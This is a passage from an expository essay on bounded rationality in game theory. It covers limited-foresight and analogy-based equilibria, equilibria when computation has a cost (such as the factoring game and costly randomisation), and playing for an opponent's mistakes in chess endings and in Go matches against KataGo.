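He had good conditions for finding a weakness. The match lasted three weeks, he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. But Ataraxos drew a new starting arrangement at random for every game, so he could not prepare for a particular one. Visitors to the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against it and won two.

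Niemeijer had even more practice in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. He first played 50 games against the Barrage program's network without search, winning 21, drawing three and losing 26. He then played 50 against the full program, which adds search, and did worse despite the earlier practice, winning 14, drawing five and losing 31.

These results leave little doubt that Ataraxos plays better than the best people, but they put no upper limit on how exploitable it is. KataGo was also superhuman, yet it had a weakness against rings, which an attacking program needed a very large number of games to find. Niemeijer had only 20 games of full Stratego in which to find a similar weakness in Ataraxos.

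## What will players do if each sees only part of the way ahead?

A player who searches by minimax predicts that her opponent will always choose the reply she rates worst for herself. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, gives reasons to doubt this even in chess. The opponent estimates positions in his own way, so his estimates may not be the exact opposite of hers, and he may look a different number of moves ahead.

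Suppose White can sacrifice a knight. She estimates the position at −0.5 if Black declines and +1 if he accepts. The sacrifice's minimax value is −0.5, so she plays a quiet move worth 0. But Black judges positions by counting pieces, so he would have accepted the knight.

Minimax is still defensible as advice in zero-sum games. If White's estimates are close to the true values, her minimax move guarantees her roughly the true value of the position however Black plays, and his mistakes can only help her. This guarantee suits a program that expects strong opponents, but it doesn't mean Black will play as minimax predicts.

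Outside zero-sum games, even this defence fails. In an example of Jehiel's, players A and B take turns to pass or take, and taking ends the game:

| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes on move 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B takes on move 2 | 8/3 | 2 |
| A takes on move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A passes on move 3 | 0 | 4 |

If each player maximises their own payoff, backward induction shows that A would take on move 3. B therefore takes on move 2, for 2 points instead of 1, and A passes on move 1. If A used minimax, he would expect B to pass on move 2, because that would limit him to 2 points instead of 8/3. But B would lose a point by passing, and she gains nothing from A's loss.

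Jehiel reviews three other ways to predict what players will do when they can't solve a game but have played it many times. In all three, each player has an incomplete picture of the game, but experience has made that picture correct about the parts it covers.

### Correct forecasts over a short distance

In a *limited foresight equilibrium*, each player forecasts only the next few moves, including their own, and chooses what looks best on that basis. The forecasts are correct. Jehiel illustrates this with a single player who makes up to three choices and adds up the payoffs:

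1. At the first choice, Down pays 1 and ends the game. Up pays 0 and leads to the second choice.
2. At the second choice, Up pays 2 and Down pays 0.
3. At the third choice, Up pays −½ and Down −1 if he went Up at the second. If he went Down at the second, Up pays 2 and Down −1.

The best he can do is to go Up, Down, Up, for a total of 2.

Suppose he can see one choice beyond the present one. At the second choice, he sees that Up leads to 2 − ½ = 1½ and Down to 0 + 2 = 2, so he goes Down. At the first choice, he knows from experience that he would go Down at the second, but he can't forecast the third. Jehiel assumes that he gives its two options equal weight, which makes Up worth 0 + 0 + ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½. Down is worth 1, so he goes Down and earns 1 instead of 2. (The review has a misprint here: the value 1, printed as the value of Up, belongs to Down.)

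He might instead plan his own moves freely as far as he can see. He would then go Up at the first choice, intending to go Up again and collect 2. But at the second choice he would see further and go Down. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Jehiel objects that after enough games the player would notice that he never carries out his plan, and would stop believing in it.

The planner does better here, though the objection is reasonable. He abandons his plan and goes Up, Down, Up, which earns the full 2. Jehiel's player must also have learned what he would do at the second choice, which he never reaches in equilibrium. If he learned this by trying Up several times, he would have earned the 2 each time too. The equilibrium holds only if he remembers what he did in those trials but not what he earned.

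*Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) compares the same two approaches in a game where two players take turns to give or refuse. A player who gives loses 2 and the other player gains 3. The game has a small chance of ending after each turn. Both players give until one refuses, and after that neither gives again. Each looks three turns ahead: her own turn, the other player's, and her next one.

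If a player plans freely, she intends to give now, receive 3 and refuse next time, for a total of −2 + 3 + 0 = 1. Refusing now would bring her 0, so she gives. On her next turn she makes the same plan and gives again, so her forecast of her own behaviour is always wrong. Both players benefit from this error, because a player who forecast her own behaviour correctly would expect −2 + 3 − 2 = −1 and refuse at once.

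A correct forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a man may collect a payment every day, and the payment grows by 10 percent a day whether or not he collects it. He should collect every day. But if he considers only today and tomorrow, and expects to skip the day after he collects, he thinks that taking 1.00 today means missing 1.10 tomorrow. So he skips today and collects tomorrow. He continues this way and misses half the payments, although his forecasts are always right.

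Rubinstein doubts that either approach captures limited foresight. Under the approach with correct forecasts, which he links to Jehiel's work, a player treats her own future behaviour as given even though she can influence it. Under the other approach, a player plans freely and knows what the others will do but not what she will do herself. He wrote that modelling such games "remains a great challenge".

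Both approaches also set a sharp limit on how far ahead a player sees. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a person carries an inference from one fact to the next, so she may predict one thing well and another, equally near, badly.

### Knowing only averages

In an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, each player sorts the opponent's decisions into groups and knows only the opponent's average behavior in each group. These averages are correct, and each player chooses the best response to them.

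Suppose B puts A's two decisions in the three-move game in one group. A passes on move 1, because taking would leave him one point worse off, and takes on move 3. If B always passes, A faces both decisions equally often, so he passes half the time. B therefore expects him to pass on move 3 with probability ½, which makes her own pass worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. Taking gives her only 2, so she passes, and A then takes on move 3 and leaves her with 1.

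B can't settle on taking instead. If she always took, the game would never reach move 3, and she would only ever see A pass on move 1. She would then expect him to pass on move 3 too, and passing would seem worth 4.

In a *valuation equilibrium*, which Jehiel developed with Dov Samet, each player sorts their own moves into groups and knows the average payoff that has followed the moves in each group. They choose the available move whose group has the highest average, without predicting what the other players will do.

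Suppose A groups his two passes together and values each of his other moves separately, while B values every move separately. If A always took on move 3, B would always take on move 2, and A's passes would average 8/3. That is more than the 2 A gets from taking on move 3, so he would want to pass there, even though passing there gives him 0. If A always passed on move 3, B would pass too, and A's passes would average 0.

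The equilibrium lies in between. A passes on move 3 a third of the time, so B averages 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from passing, the same as from taking. B passes half the time, so A averages 1/2 × 8/3 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 = 2 from passing, the same as from taking on move 3.

| Prediction | Result | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| backward induction | B takes on move 2 | 8/3 | 2 |
| B groups A's decisions | A takes on move 3 | 2 | 1 |
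| A groups his own passes | the game ends on move 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |

If both players instead have limited foresight and see one move ahead, Jehiel finds the same result as backward induction. To predict play in this game, we therefore need to know in what way the players' knowledge is limited, as well as how much.

Of the three, valuation equilibrium is closest to how a game-playing program uses an evaluation function. A formula like Shannon's in effect groups positions with the same counts. If a programmer fits the weights to the results of finished games, each score reflects an average over its group. Jehiel notes that these formulas usually just add up their features, while valuation equilibrium doesn't require this.

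### When seeing further costs a player

In lookahead pathology, deeper search makes the choice worse because the estimates contain errors. Jehiel gives a game in which a player loses by seeing further even though every forecast is correct. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and they continue to take turns. Each turn pays both players according to the latest choice and the one before it (player 1's payoff comes first):

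| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Player 2 always considers the present turn and the next. Suppose player 1 considers only the present turn. He answers L with D, which gives him 3 instead of 1, and answers R with U, which gives him 2 instead of 1. After D, player 2 can choose L and get 5 now and 5 on the next turn, or choose R and get 6 now and 2 on the next. She therefore chooses L every time, and player 1 gets 3 on every turn.

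Now suppose player 1 is far-sighted. After R, he expects player 2 to choose L next whatever he does. Choosing D brings him 1 + 3 = 4 and choosing U brings him 2 + 1 = 3, so he chooses D. Player 2 can therefore choose R without suffering for it. She can't choose R every time, because if he expected another R he would choose U, which would bring him 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 1 + 1 = 2. In equilibrium she alternates between L and R, and player 1 averages only 2.

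Player 1 chooses D on every turn in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from his moves whether he is short-sighted. But if player 2 chose R, a short-sighted player 1 would answer with U, and this keeps her from trying R. When he is far-sighted, she stops choosing L, and he gets less than the 3 he would have got if she had continued.

In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect foresight can't hurt a player whose opponent also has it. If the value of the game to player 1 is v, he can secure at least v with perfect foresight. An opponent with perfect foresight can hold him to at most v, so he can't get more by seeing less.

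Jehiel considers this a weak argument for looking further ahead. It compares limited foresight only with perfect foresight, so it doesn't show that looking six moves ahead is better than looking five. It also fails if the opponent's foresight is limited, because a short-sighted player may then get more than v.

### Beliefs about what the other player can see

*Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) begins with a chess ending. Black has a king on f8 and a pawn on h3, and White has a king on g5 and pawns on e6 and f7. Black is short of time and moves his pawn to h2, because it can become a queen on the next move. White's king goes to f6. Black's only legal move is now to promote the pawn, and White checkmates by advancing a pawn to e7.

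In *games with short sight*, the player to move sees only some of the possible continuations. She might see ten moves along one line and only one along another. She judges the positions where the visible lines stop by a ranked list of properties. Black might rank checkmating White first, then drawing, then being ahead in material, with each property outweighing everything below it. The player applies backward induction to the part she can see and makes the first move of the solution. The next player then does the same with what he can see.

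Grossi and Turrini prove that every such game has a solution of this kind, even if the game can go on forever, because each player sees only a finite part of it. Opponents follow their own lists instead of trying to hurt the player to move, so the method also works outside zero-sum games. But she still assumes that they see everything she sees and that everyone knows everyone's list, so she would never set a trap in the hope that an opponent will miss it.

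*Computing Rational Decisions in Extensive Games With Limited Foresight* (Turrini, 2016) removes this restriction. Each player has beliefs about what the others will see and how they will estimate it, about what those players believe about each other, and so on. Players estimate positions with random playouts instead of the ranked lists.

A longer version, dated 2018, works through an example with three players. Ann can end the game at result g or let Bob move. Bob can end it at f or let Charles move, and Charles chooses between d and e. Ann likes d best, then g, and likes e and f least. Turrini gives her these beliefs:

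- Charles will notice only d.
- Bob will notice e and f but not d, and he prefers e to f.

Ann reasons that Bob, hoping for e, will let Charles move, and that Charles will then choose d. She therefore lets Bob move. If she thought that Bob could also see d and expected Charles to choose it, she would expect Bob to end the game at f, which he prefers to d, so she would choose g instead.

Turrini proves that these games always have a solution. It is the same as the one found by backward induction if all players see the rest of the game, judge it correctly and believe that the others do too. He also states that computation time grows only polynomially with the number of positions.

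The proof sketch in the longer version assumes that the depth of the game tree is at most the logarithm of the number of positions. This is true of trees that branch evenly, but not of a long pass-or-take game. With 30 decisions, that game has only 61 positions, yet a first player who sees all of them could have a separate belief for each of 2²⁹ (about 537 million) chains such as "what the fourth mover thinks the ninth mover sees". The algorithm would have to work through them all, so the bound does not seem to hold in general.

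Turrini's players also can't believe that another player sees a continuation they don't see. His model therefore leaves out a weak chess player who knows that her opponent sees more than she does. *Limited-perception games* (2024) covers a case like this in single-round games, where some players see the payoffs more coarsely than others. The weaker player doesn't know exactly what the stronger one sees, so she considers every way he might see the game and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff.

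Turrini offers his model as a possible answer to Rubinstein's challenge, and it meets both of Rubinstein's objections. A player chooses her own later moves, as far ahead as she can see, instead of treating them as given. She works out the other players' moves from her beliefs about them instead of knowing their plans. However, the model does not guarantee that those beliefs are correct.

### What happens when everyone looks ahead

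Mirrokni and colleagues study how well a group does as a whole when all its members use lookahead. The total payoff is fixed in a zero-sum game, so this question arises only in other games. They prove that the answer depends heavily on the game.

Looking ahead helps when people share costs. Suppose ten people split the cost of a road that costs 9, so each pays 0.9, and another road would cost 1 in total. Anyone who switches alone pays 1, so a person who considers only her own move stays. If she looks one move further, she sees that the next person would then pay 1 on the old road but 0.5 on the new one. He would join her, so she switches. With n people in games like this, the total cost can be n times the minimum if they consider only their own moves, but it is at most n/k times the minimum if they look k moves ahead.

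Lookahead can also benefit society at the players' expense. Two firms take turns to set their output, production is free, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each firm considers only its immediate profit, both end up producing 1/3. Now suppose each also counts its profit after the rival's next move, and expects the rival to answer an output of q with (1 − q)/2. If the rival currently produces r, the firm chooses q to maximise

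q(1 − q − r) + q(1 − q)/2

which gives q = 1/2 − r/3. Both firms then end up producing 3/8, which is 12.5 percent more than before. The price falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and each firm's profit falls by about 16 percent. The combined benefit to firms and customers rises by 5.5 percent. Looking further ahead doesn't raise it any more: the gain approaches 4.9 percent as the firms look further and further ahead.

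In auctions for advertising space on search pages, bidders who consider only their own move can reach equilibria that are arbitrarily far from the best allocation. If they also allow for the worst possible next bid by a rival, the best places always go to the advertisers who value them most. If they allow for an average next bid instead, this does not always happen, but the total value always stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Mirrokni and colleagues give an example with four bidders in which the total is 9,388, which is 2.5 percent below the best possible total of 9,633. Their results assume that each advertiser bids as high as possible without risking harm from a rival who bids just below.

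Suppose drivers choose routes through a network in which each road slows down in proportion to its traffic. If they look one move further ahead, the total delay is provably at most (1 + √5)², or about 10.5, times the minimum. The guarantee for drivers who don't look ahead is similar.

In another game, looking ahead is disastrous. Two players each choose B, T or G, and each player's payoff is the amount by which the total would fall if she dropped out. If both choose G, the total is 1,000 and each gets 5. If both choose B, the total is only 12 and each gets 6. A player who looks one reply ahead expects these results:

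| Her choice | Reply she expects | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B | T | 6 |
| T | G | 4 |
| G | G | 5 |

Both players therefore choose B. If they had considered only their immediate payoffs, they would have ended up with G and a total of 1,000. We can make that total as large as we like without changing the payoffs in the table, so there is no limit to how much the group can lose.

### Which mistakes would practice correct?

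In the output example, each firm is wrong about the other on every turn. It expects its rival to cut output to 0.3125 in reply, but the rival goes on producing 0.375. Mirrokni and colleagues point out that this happens because a player who looks two moves ahead has to treat the next player as looking only one move ahead, even when that player also looks two. A firm that watched its rival would probably notice this within a few rounds, so the 12.5 percent increase is more plausible for firms that have just entered a market than for firms that have long competed.

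If only one firm looks ahead, it can correctly forecast its rival's reply. Suppose it cares only about its profit after the rival replies. It then produces 1/2, the rival produces 1/4 as expected, and the far-sighted firm earns 1/8 instead of the usual 1/9.

The players who both choose B would find their mistake harder to detect. Each expects the other to reply with T and sees B instead, but still receives the payoff of 6 she expected, so a player who tracked only her own payoffs would not notice the mistake.

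With analogy-based expectations, by contrast, B's averages about A's behaviour are correct, but she expects 2.5 from passing and gets 1 every time. If she compared that 1 with the 2 she gets from taking, she would start to take. Her mistake can last only if she watches A's moves and pays little attention to her own results. Jehiel therefore suggests using this kind of model where people mainly observe what others do and learn their own payoffs late or not at all. Where they mainly observe their own payoffs, he suggests models like valuation equilibrium, which requires the least of the players because they don't even need to know the structure of the game.

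Jehiel's concepts therefore suit people who have played the same game many times, such as club players who often play the same opening against each other. Turrini's model is better suited to a first meeting, when a player has to guess what a stranger will overlook. Its prediction is only as good as our information about those guesses, which could change after a few games against the same opponent.

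## What is an equilibrium when computation has a cost?

*An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, 2006) introduced the *factoring game*. Alice writes down a whole number of a fixed length, and Bob tries to split it into its prime factors. If he succeeds, she pays him a dollar. Otherwise, he pays her a dollar. The game is finite, and Bob has a winning reply to every number Alice can write, so its true value is a win for Bob.

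If Alice writes 8,051, Bob can find 83 × 97 by trying the first 23 primes. But if she uses a computer to multiply two primes of 1,000 digits each, Bob would have to try more than 10⁹⁹⁵ primes. Faster methods exist, but none could factor the number on any computer in use today, so in practice Alice wins. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow, and she would lose this advantage if somebody found a fast method.

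In the factoring game, unlike in chess, everybody knows the true value, but it is a poor guide for bounded agents. It predicts the wrong winner. It also misleads Alice about which number to choose, because every number loses against best play, so a small number looks as good as the product of two enormous primes. Backward induction assumes Bob can make any reply the rules allow, even if he has no practical way to find it.

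### Subtracting the cost of a strategy

Ben-Sasson and colleagues give each strategy a cost and subtract it from the payoff:

net payoff = payoff in the original game − cost of the player's own strategy

Suppose two people each buy a program to play one game of chess for a prize of $100,000. Program A costs $10,000 and program B, which is stronger, costs $50,000. Ignoring draws, these are White's chances of winning and the expected net payoffs in thousands of dollars:

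| White buys | Black buys | White wins | White's net payoff | Black's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 55% | 45 | 35 |
| A | B | 13% | 3 | 37 |
| B | A | 93% | 43 | −3 |
| B | B | 51% | 1 | −1 |

Program B raises White's chances of winning by 38 percentage points, whatever Black buys. That is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White buys A. B raises Black's chances by 42 points, which is worth $42,000, so Black buys B. In the only equilibrium, Black wins 87 percent of the time, although both players face the same prices and White has the better chances whenever they use the same program.

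The net payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the usual minimax theorem, which guarantees a value for two-player zero-sum games, doesn't apply directly. Ben-Sasson and colleagues get around this by imagining that each player pays the price of their program to the opponent instead of to a shop. White's payoffs, in thousands, then become:

| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55 | 53 |
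| White buys B | 53 | 51 |

In this imaginary game, the two players' payoffs always add up to 100, so the minimax theorem applies and gives the game a value of 53 for White. Each player still pays the same amount for each program as in the real game, and neither can affect what the other pays them. Their best choices are therefore the same in both games, and so are the equilibria.

This gives the generalised minimax theorem. If the original payoffs add up to k and the imaginary game has value v, White has a strategy that guarantees at least v minus Black's computation cost, and Black has one that guarantees at least k − v minus White's computation cost. In equilibrium, White gets 53 − 50 = 3 and Black gets 47 − 10 = 37, as in the table.

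Several useful properties of zero-sum games still hold. Any optimal strategy for White forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for Black, so the players don't have to coordinate. A computer can find these strategies in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Players can also learn them through repeated play. In *fictitious play*, each player answers the mixture of strategies that the opponent has used so far, and in the long run these mixtures approach equilibrium. Methods that drive a player's average regret to zero also lead to equilibrium in this way, and some require players to observe only their own payoffs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues also use the imaginary game to prove these convergence results, since regrets and best replies are the same there as in the real game.

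When computation has a cost, different equilibria may also give different results, because a player may have two equally good strategies that affect the opponent differently. In one example, a player gets 2 from either strategy, but the opponent gets 4 under one and 3 under the other. Having the better side no longer guarantees a player at least an equal share, as the chess example shows for White.

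The proof requires each player's cost to depend only on that player's own strategy. If White and Black rented their computers by the hour, a stubborn defence by Black could make White's program more expensive to run, so the theorem would not apply.

### When random play costs extra

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) proposes a model in which players choose programs and incur a cost for running them. The cost may depend on the program's running time, memory use or length, and may differ from one input to another. The definition of equilibrium is the same as before, except that programs replace strategies.

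A game in which computation has a cost may have no equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is an example when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, a program that always plays the same move costs 1, and a program that randomises costs 2.

1. Suppose Alice's program randomises. Its expected result is an average of the results of rock, paper and scissors against Bob's program, so at least one fixed move does as well. That move costs less, so Alice gains by switching to it.
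2. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so in an equilibrium both would have to play fixed moves.
3. If both play fixed moves, at least one player isn't winning. That player gains by switching to the move that beats the opponent's.

The argument holds however small the extra cost of randomising is, but if that cost is tiny, the lack of an equilibrium matters little. When both players choose each move a third of the time, neither can gain more than the extra cost by switching strategy. If the extra cost is 0.001, a player may reasonably not bother to look for something better. With Halpern and Pass's costs, the possible gain is 1, as much as the prize for winning.

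A game may have no equilibrium even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play requires choosing each move with probability exactly 1/3, but a program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can only produce probabilities of the form m/2ᵀ. It can still get extremely close to 1/3 by tossing the coin twice and playing rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails, it tosses twice more. If the program plays rock when all 10,000 tosses come up tails, it is almost impossible to exploit.

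Ben-Sasson and colleagues avoid the problem because mixing adds no cost in their model. A mixture costs the average of the strategies in it, so if rock, paper and scissors each cost 1, so does any mixture of them. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium also exists in their model if randomising is costless, players choose from a finite set of non-random programs, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the payoffs and probabilities are computable. One defence of treating mixing as costless, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, is that players need not randomise. Each may use a fixed program, with the probabilities describing what the others believe about which program it is.

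Players may also need less randomness than the usual theory requires. Suppose a tennis player serves left or right many times while the receiver tries to predict the side. The server can toss a coin a few times and use a formula to expand the results into a long sequence that no quick program can predict much better than chance. Such formulas exist if problems like factoring are hard enough. Halpern and Pass show that if the computing effort of predicting the serves outweighs the slight advantage it gives the receiver, there is an equilibrium in which the server uses the formula and the receiver doesn't try to predict.

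A game may lack an equilibrium for reasons other than the computation that randomizing requires. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) constructs a series of ever larger zero-sum games with hidden information. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the series has no equilibrium in polynomial-time programs. The paper connects this to a "computational arms race", in which players keep having a reason to switch to a program that runs longer or uses a faster algorithm.

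### Who wins the factoring game?

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) shrink a player's payoff by a constant fraction for every step of computation. If the payoff falls by one part in a million per step, a player who computes for a million steps keeps about 37 percent of it. In their version of the factoring game, the winner gets 2 and the loser 1 before this reduction. They study what happens as the reduction per step approaches zero, as it would if computers kept getting faster. Bob's computer may be faster than Alice's, but only by a polynomial factor.

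If factoring is hard on average, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice writes a long random number and Bob gives up at once. Their payoffs approach 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. If a fast method almost always factors Alice's numbers, however she generates them, and Bob's computer is sufficiently faster than hers, Bob gets the payoff of 2 in every equilibrium. The winner therefore depends on how hard factoring is, although the game's true value does not. Even when factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which Alice writes the number 2 and Bob wins. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, would naturally choose the equilibrium that is better for her.

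Reducing payoffs as players take more time can also create an equilibrium where none existed. Suppose two players each name a whole number and whoever names the larger one wins a pot of money. If time does not affect payoffs, there is no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. When payoffs shrink with time, there is an equilibrium in which both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the prize becomes worthless.

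### Limited memory in repeated games

If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly T times, backward induction leads them to defect throughout. Both should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman considers players who must each use a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. A result he published in 1985 shows that for any whole number k and any sufficiently large T, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. The players begin with a long, complicated sequence of moves, which Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded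 Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls "a password to heaven". Following it uses up the states a machine would need to recognise that the end is near and defect. If the number of states grows exponentially with T at a fast enough rate, the ordinary equilibria return. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this kind of cooperation as fragile because noise would disrupt the pattern.

Halpern and Pass get cooperation more simply, by subtracting points when a player's program uses memory. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and a player who defects alone gets 5. *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It needs no memory because the game supplies that move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points, but a program needs memory to count the rounds. If payoffs shrink by 10 percent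 per round, those 2 points are worth only about 0.01 in a game of 50 rounds, so a slightly larger penalty for memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium. In a game of ten rounds, the penalty would have to be about 0.7.

### The cost of choosing a strategy

These models count the cost of using a strategy but not the cost of working out which one to use. The chess players know how often each program beats the other before they buy, and Halpern and Pass assume that players know what every program costs and which is best. The models therefore replace the problem of choosing an action with the problem of choosing a program, which also takes computation. A single agent faces a similar problem when it decides what to compute.

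In the factoring game, Bob could use a program that stores a table of factors for every number Alice might write. Looking up an answer takes little time, so he would win even if factoring is hard. Fortnow and Santhanam's equilibrium, in which Alice wins, holds only because they compare Bob's program with other fixed programs. If Bob may choose a new program each time the charge for computing falls, and his charge falls faster than Alice's, no equilibrium that withstands such changes gives Alice the win. A table for all numbers of 1,000 binary digits could need around 10³⁰¹ entries, yet the model includes no charge for filling it in.

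Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when payoffs don't depend on how much computation a strategy uses. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is *PPAD-complete* for four players, and others soon extended this to three, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). Chen and Deng then proved it for two. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution. A typical problem describes a network of separate one-way paths, too large to write out, and gives one end of a path. Another end must exist, and the task is to find one. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in the class quickly, and most researchers believe none exists.

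Accepting a near-equilibrium, in which players may still gain a small amount by switching strategies, helps only to a limited extent. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that finding one remains PPAD-complete when the allowed gain shrinks as one over a polynomial in the number of strategies.

This hardness concerns the worst case, so equilibria may be easy to find in particular games. It also doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games written out as a table, with or without Ben-Sasson and colleagues' costs. But chess has far too many strategies to write out in a table. Where equilibria are hard to find, it is doubtful that players will reach one. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters to economics should think the difficulty of finding them matters too.

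Ben-Sasson and colleagues reply that in practice people simplify a large game to a few strategies. Writing a new chess program can count as a third option, with its own cost and expected payoff. Players who don't know the payoffs may still reach equilibrium by learning, in the families of games the proofs cover. This is a good answer for a company that enters the same few programs in hundreds of matches, but it doesn't help someone choosing a program for a single match.

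Halpern and Pass say that their model suits players with enough experience to know how the programs behave. They could also count the work of calculating probabilities and payoffs against the player, but they would then have to say what the best decision is for a player who hasn't calculated them. They suggest starting each player with a few programs that the player understands, including one for thinking. Thinking may produce new programs or better estimates, and the player stops thinking when the options seem good enough. They present this as work in progress and don't prove that it leads to an equilibrium.

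They also acknowledge that a model with freely chosen costs can explain anything, since a large enough cost of switching makes any strategy an equilibrium. They answer that people do keep using strategies they know aren't the best because changing takes effort. That is plausible, but we can test the explanation only if we can measure the cost separately from the behavior it is meant to explain. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they propose giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If players cooperate because keeping count takes effort, the counter should make them more likely to defect near the end.

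## Should the agent play for the true value or for the opponent's mistakes?

Suppose a player can choose between three moves in a chess ending. Moves A and B both keep a draw. Move C loses if the opponent finds one particular reply and wins if he doesn't. From earlier games she thinks that opponents like this one go wrong and lose 5 percent of the time after A and 30 percent of the time after B. If a win scores 1, a draw 0.5, and q is the probability that he finds the reply to C, her expected scores are:

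- A: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525
- B: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65
- C: 1 − q

A tablebase would list A and B as draws and C as a loss, so it gives her no reason to prefer B to A, although B earns her 0.125 more against this opponent. It also rules out C, even though C beats B whenever q is below 0.35. If she needs a win to take first prize, a draw is worth nothing to her, and C beats B whenever q is below 0.7.

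Minimax play with true values guarantees her at least 0.5 against anybody, even if she knows nothing about her opponent. But she gives up any score above 0.5 that she could get by aiming for his mistakes. C guarantees her nothing, and q is hard to learn. If q is about 0.3, she would have to see about 84 similar positions before the typical error in her estimate fell to 0.05.

A move can preserve or worsen the true value of a position for the player who makes it, but can't improve it. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, concludes that the exclamation marks chess writers give to very good moves have no meaning in game theory and must refer to the psychology of the game. The question marks they give to bad moves can have a game-theoretic meaning, because a move can turn a win into a draw or a loss.

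### Ranking moves of equal value

The player keeps her full guarantee when she chooses B over A, so even a poor model of her opponent can do little harm here. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) studies such choices in the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can usually force a win, but people find this difficult and may run into the fifty-move rule. Jansen had a program with a tablebase play the side with the rook.

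*Nosce Hostem* (Donkers, 2003) describes the two methods Jansen developed. One considers only the moves with the best true value and picks the one that leaves the opponent the smallest share of correct replies. If move A allows 20 replies, 19 of which hold the draw, and move B allows 10, seven of which hold it, the program plays B. This works well against an opponent who moves at random, but a person will find the only correct reply out of 30 if it is an obvious recapture.

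The other method gives each reply a probability based on rules of thumb about how people play. The program may also choose a move that would lose a little sooner against perfect play. Suppose one defence lasts 25 moves against perfect play and another lasts 22. If people waste an average of one move against the first and five against the second, the first lasts 26 moves and the second 27. In Jansen's experiment, people made larger errors on average against a program of this kind than against a standard tablebase program.

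This advantage disappears against a strong enough attacker. In *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, Haworth defines a range of imaginary players, from one who always chooses the best move to one who always chooses the worst. He proves that as the attacker becomes more competent, the expected number of wasted moves shrinks towards zero. Once that number falls below one, the defender can't gain by giving up a single move.

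Without a tablebase, chess programs have used a cruder setting, the *contempt factor*, which changes the value of a draw. Against a weaker opponent, a program might count a draw as −0.3 instead of 0. It then avoids repeating moves in a position it estimates at −0.2, because playing on scores higher than a draw even though it is slightly behind. Against a stronger opponent, it might count a draw as +0.3 and accept one when it is slightly ahead. Donkers reports that by 2003 most chess programs had such a setting, and that their developers also adjusted openings and evaluation functions for particular opponents. These adjustments don't predict which mistake the opponent will make.

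### Starting from a lost position

When every move loses against perfect play, the agent can play for the opponent's mistakes without giving up any true value. A strong player who accepts a large handicap starts in roughly this situation.

In July 2026, KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, a two-stone handicap in three games. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that the handicap gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points and an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. He lost the first game after a serious error in a corner, although his estimated chance had briefly passed 99 percent. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

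If Shin had had a 99 percent chance in each game, he would have lost at least one of the three only about 3 percent of the time. Three games are too few to measure his true chances, but such estimates usually come from programs that learned by playing themselves, and they don't allow for how often a person makes mistakes. Even in the two games it lost, KataGo reduced the initial lead by about 14 and 7 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours for the game.

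The match doesn't show whether KataGo could have done better by aiming for a human's particular weaknesses. A human's success in exploiting KataGo's own weakness is more informative. The researcher who learned to capture its rings of stones beat it years before Shin did, even after giving it a nine-stone head start, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat it. By ordinary standards the researcher's position was hopeless from the first move, but he won because he knew exactly which mistake KataGo would make.

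### Predicting the opponent's reply

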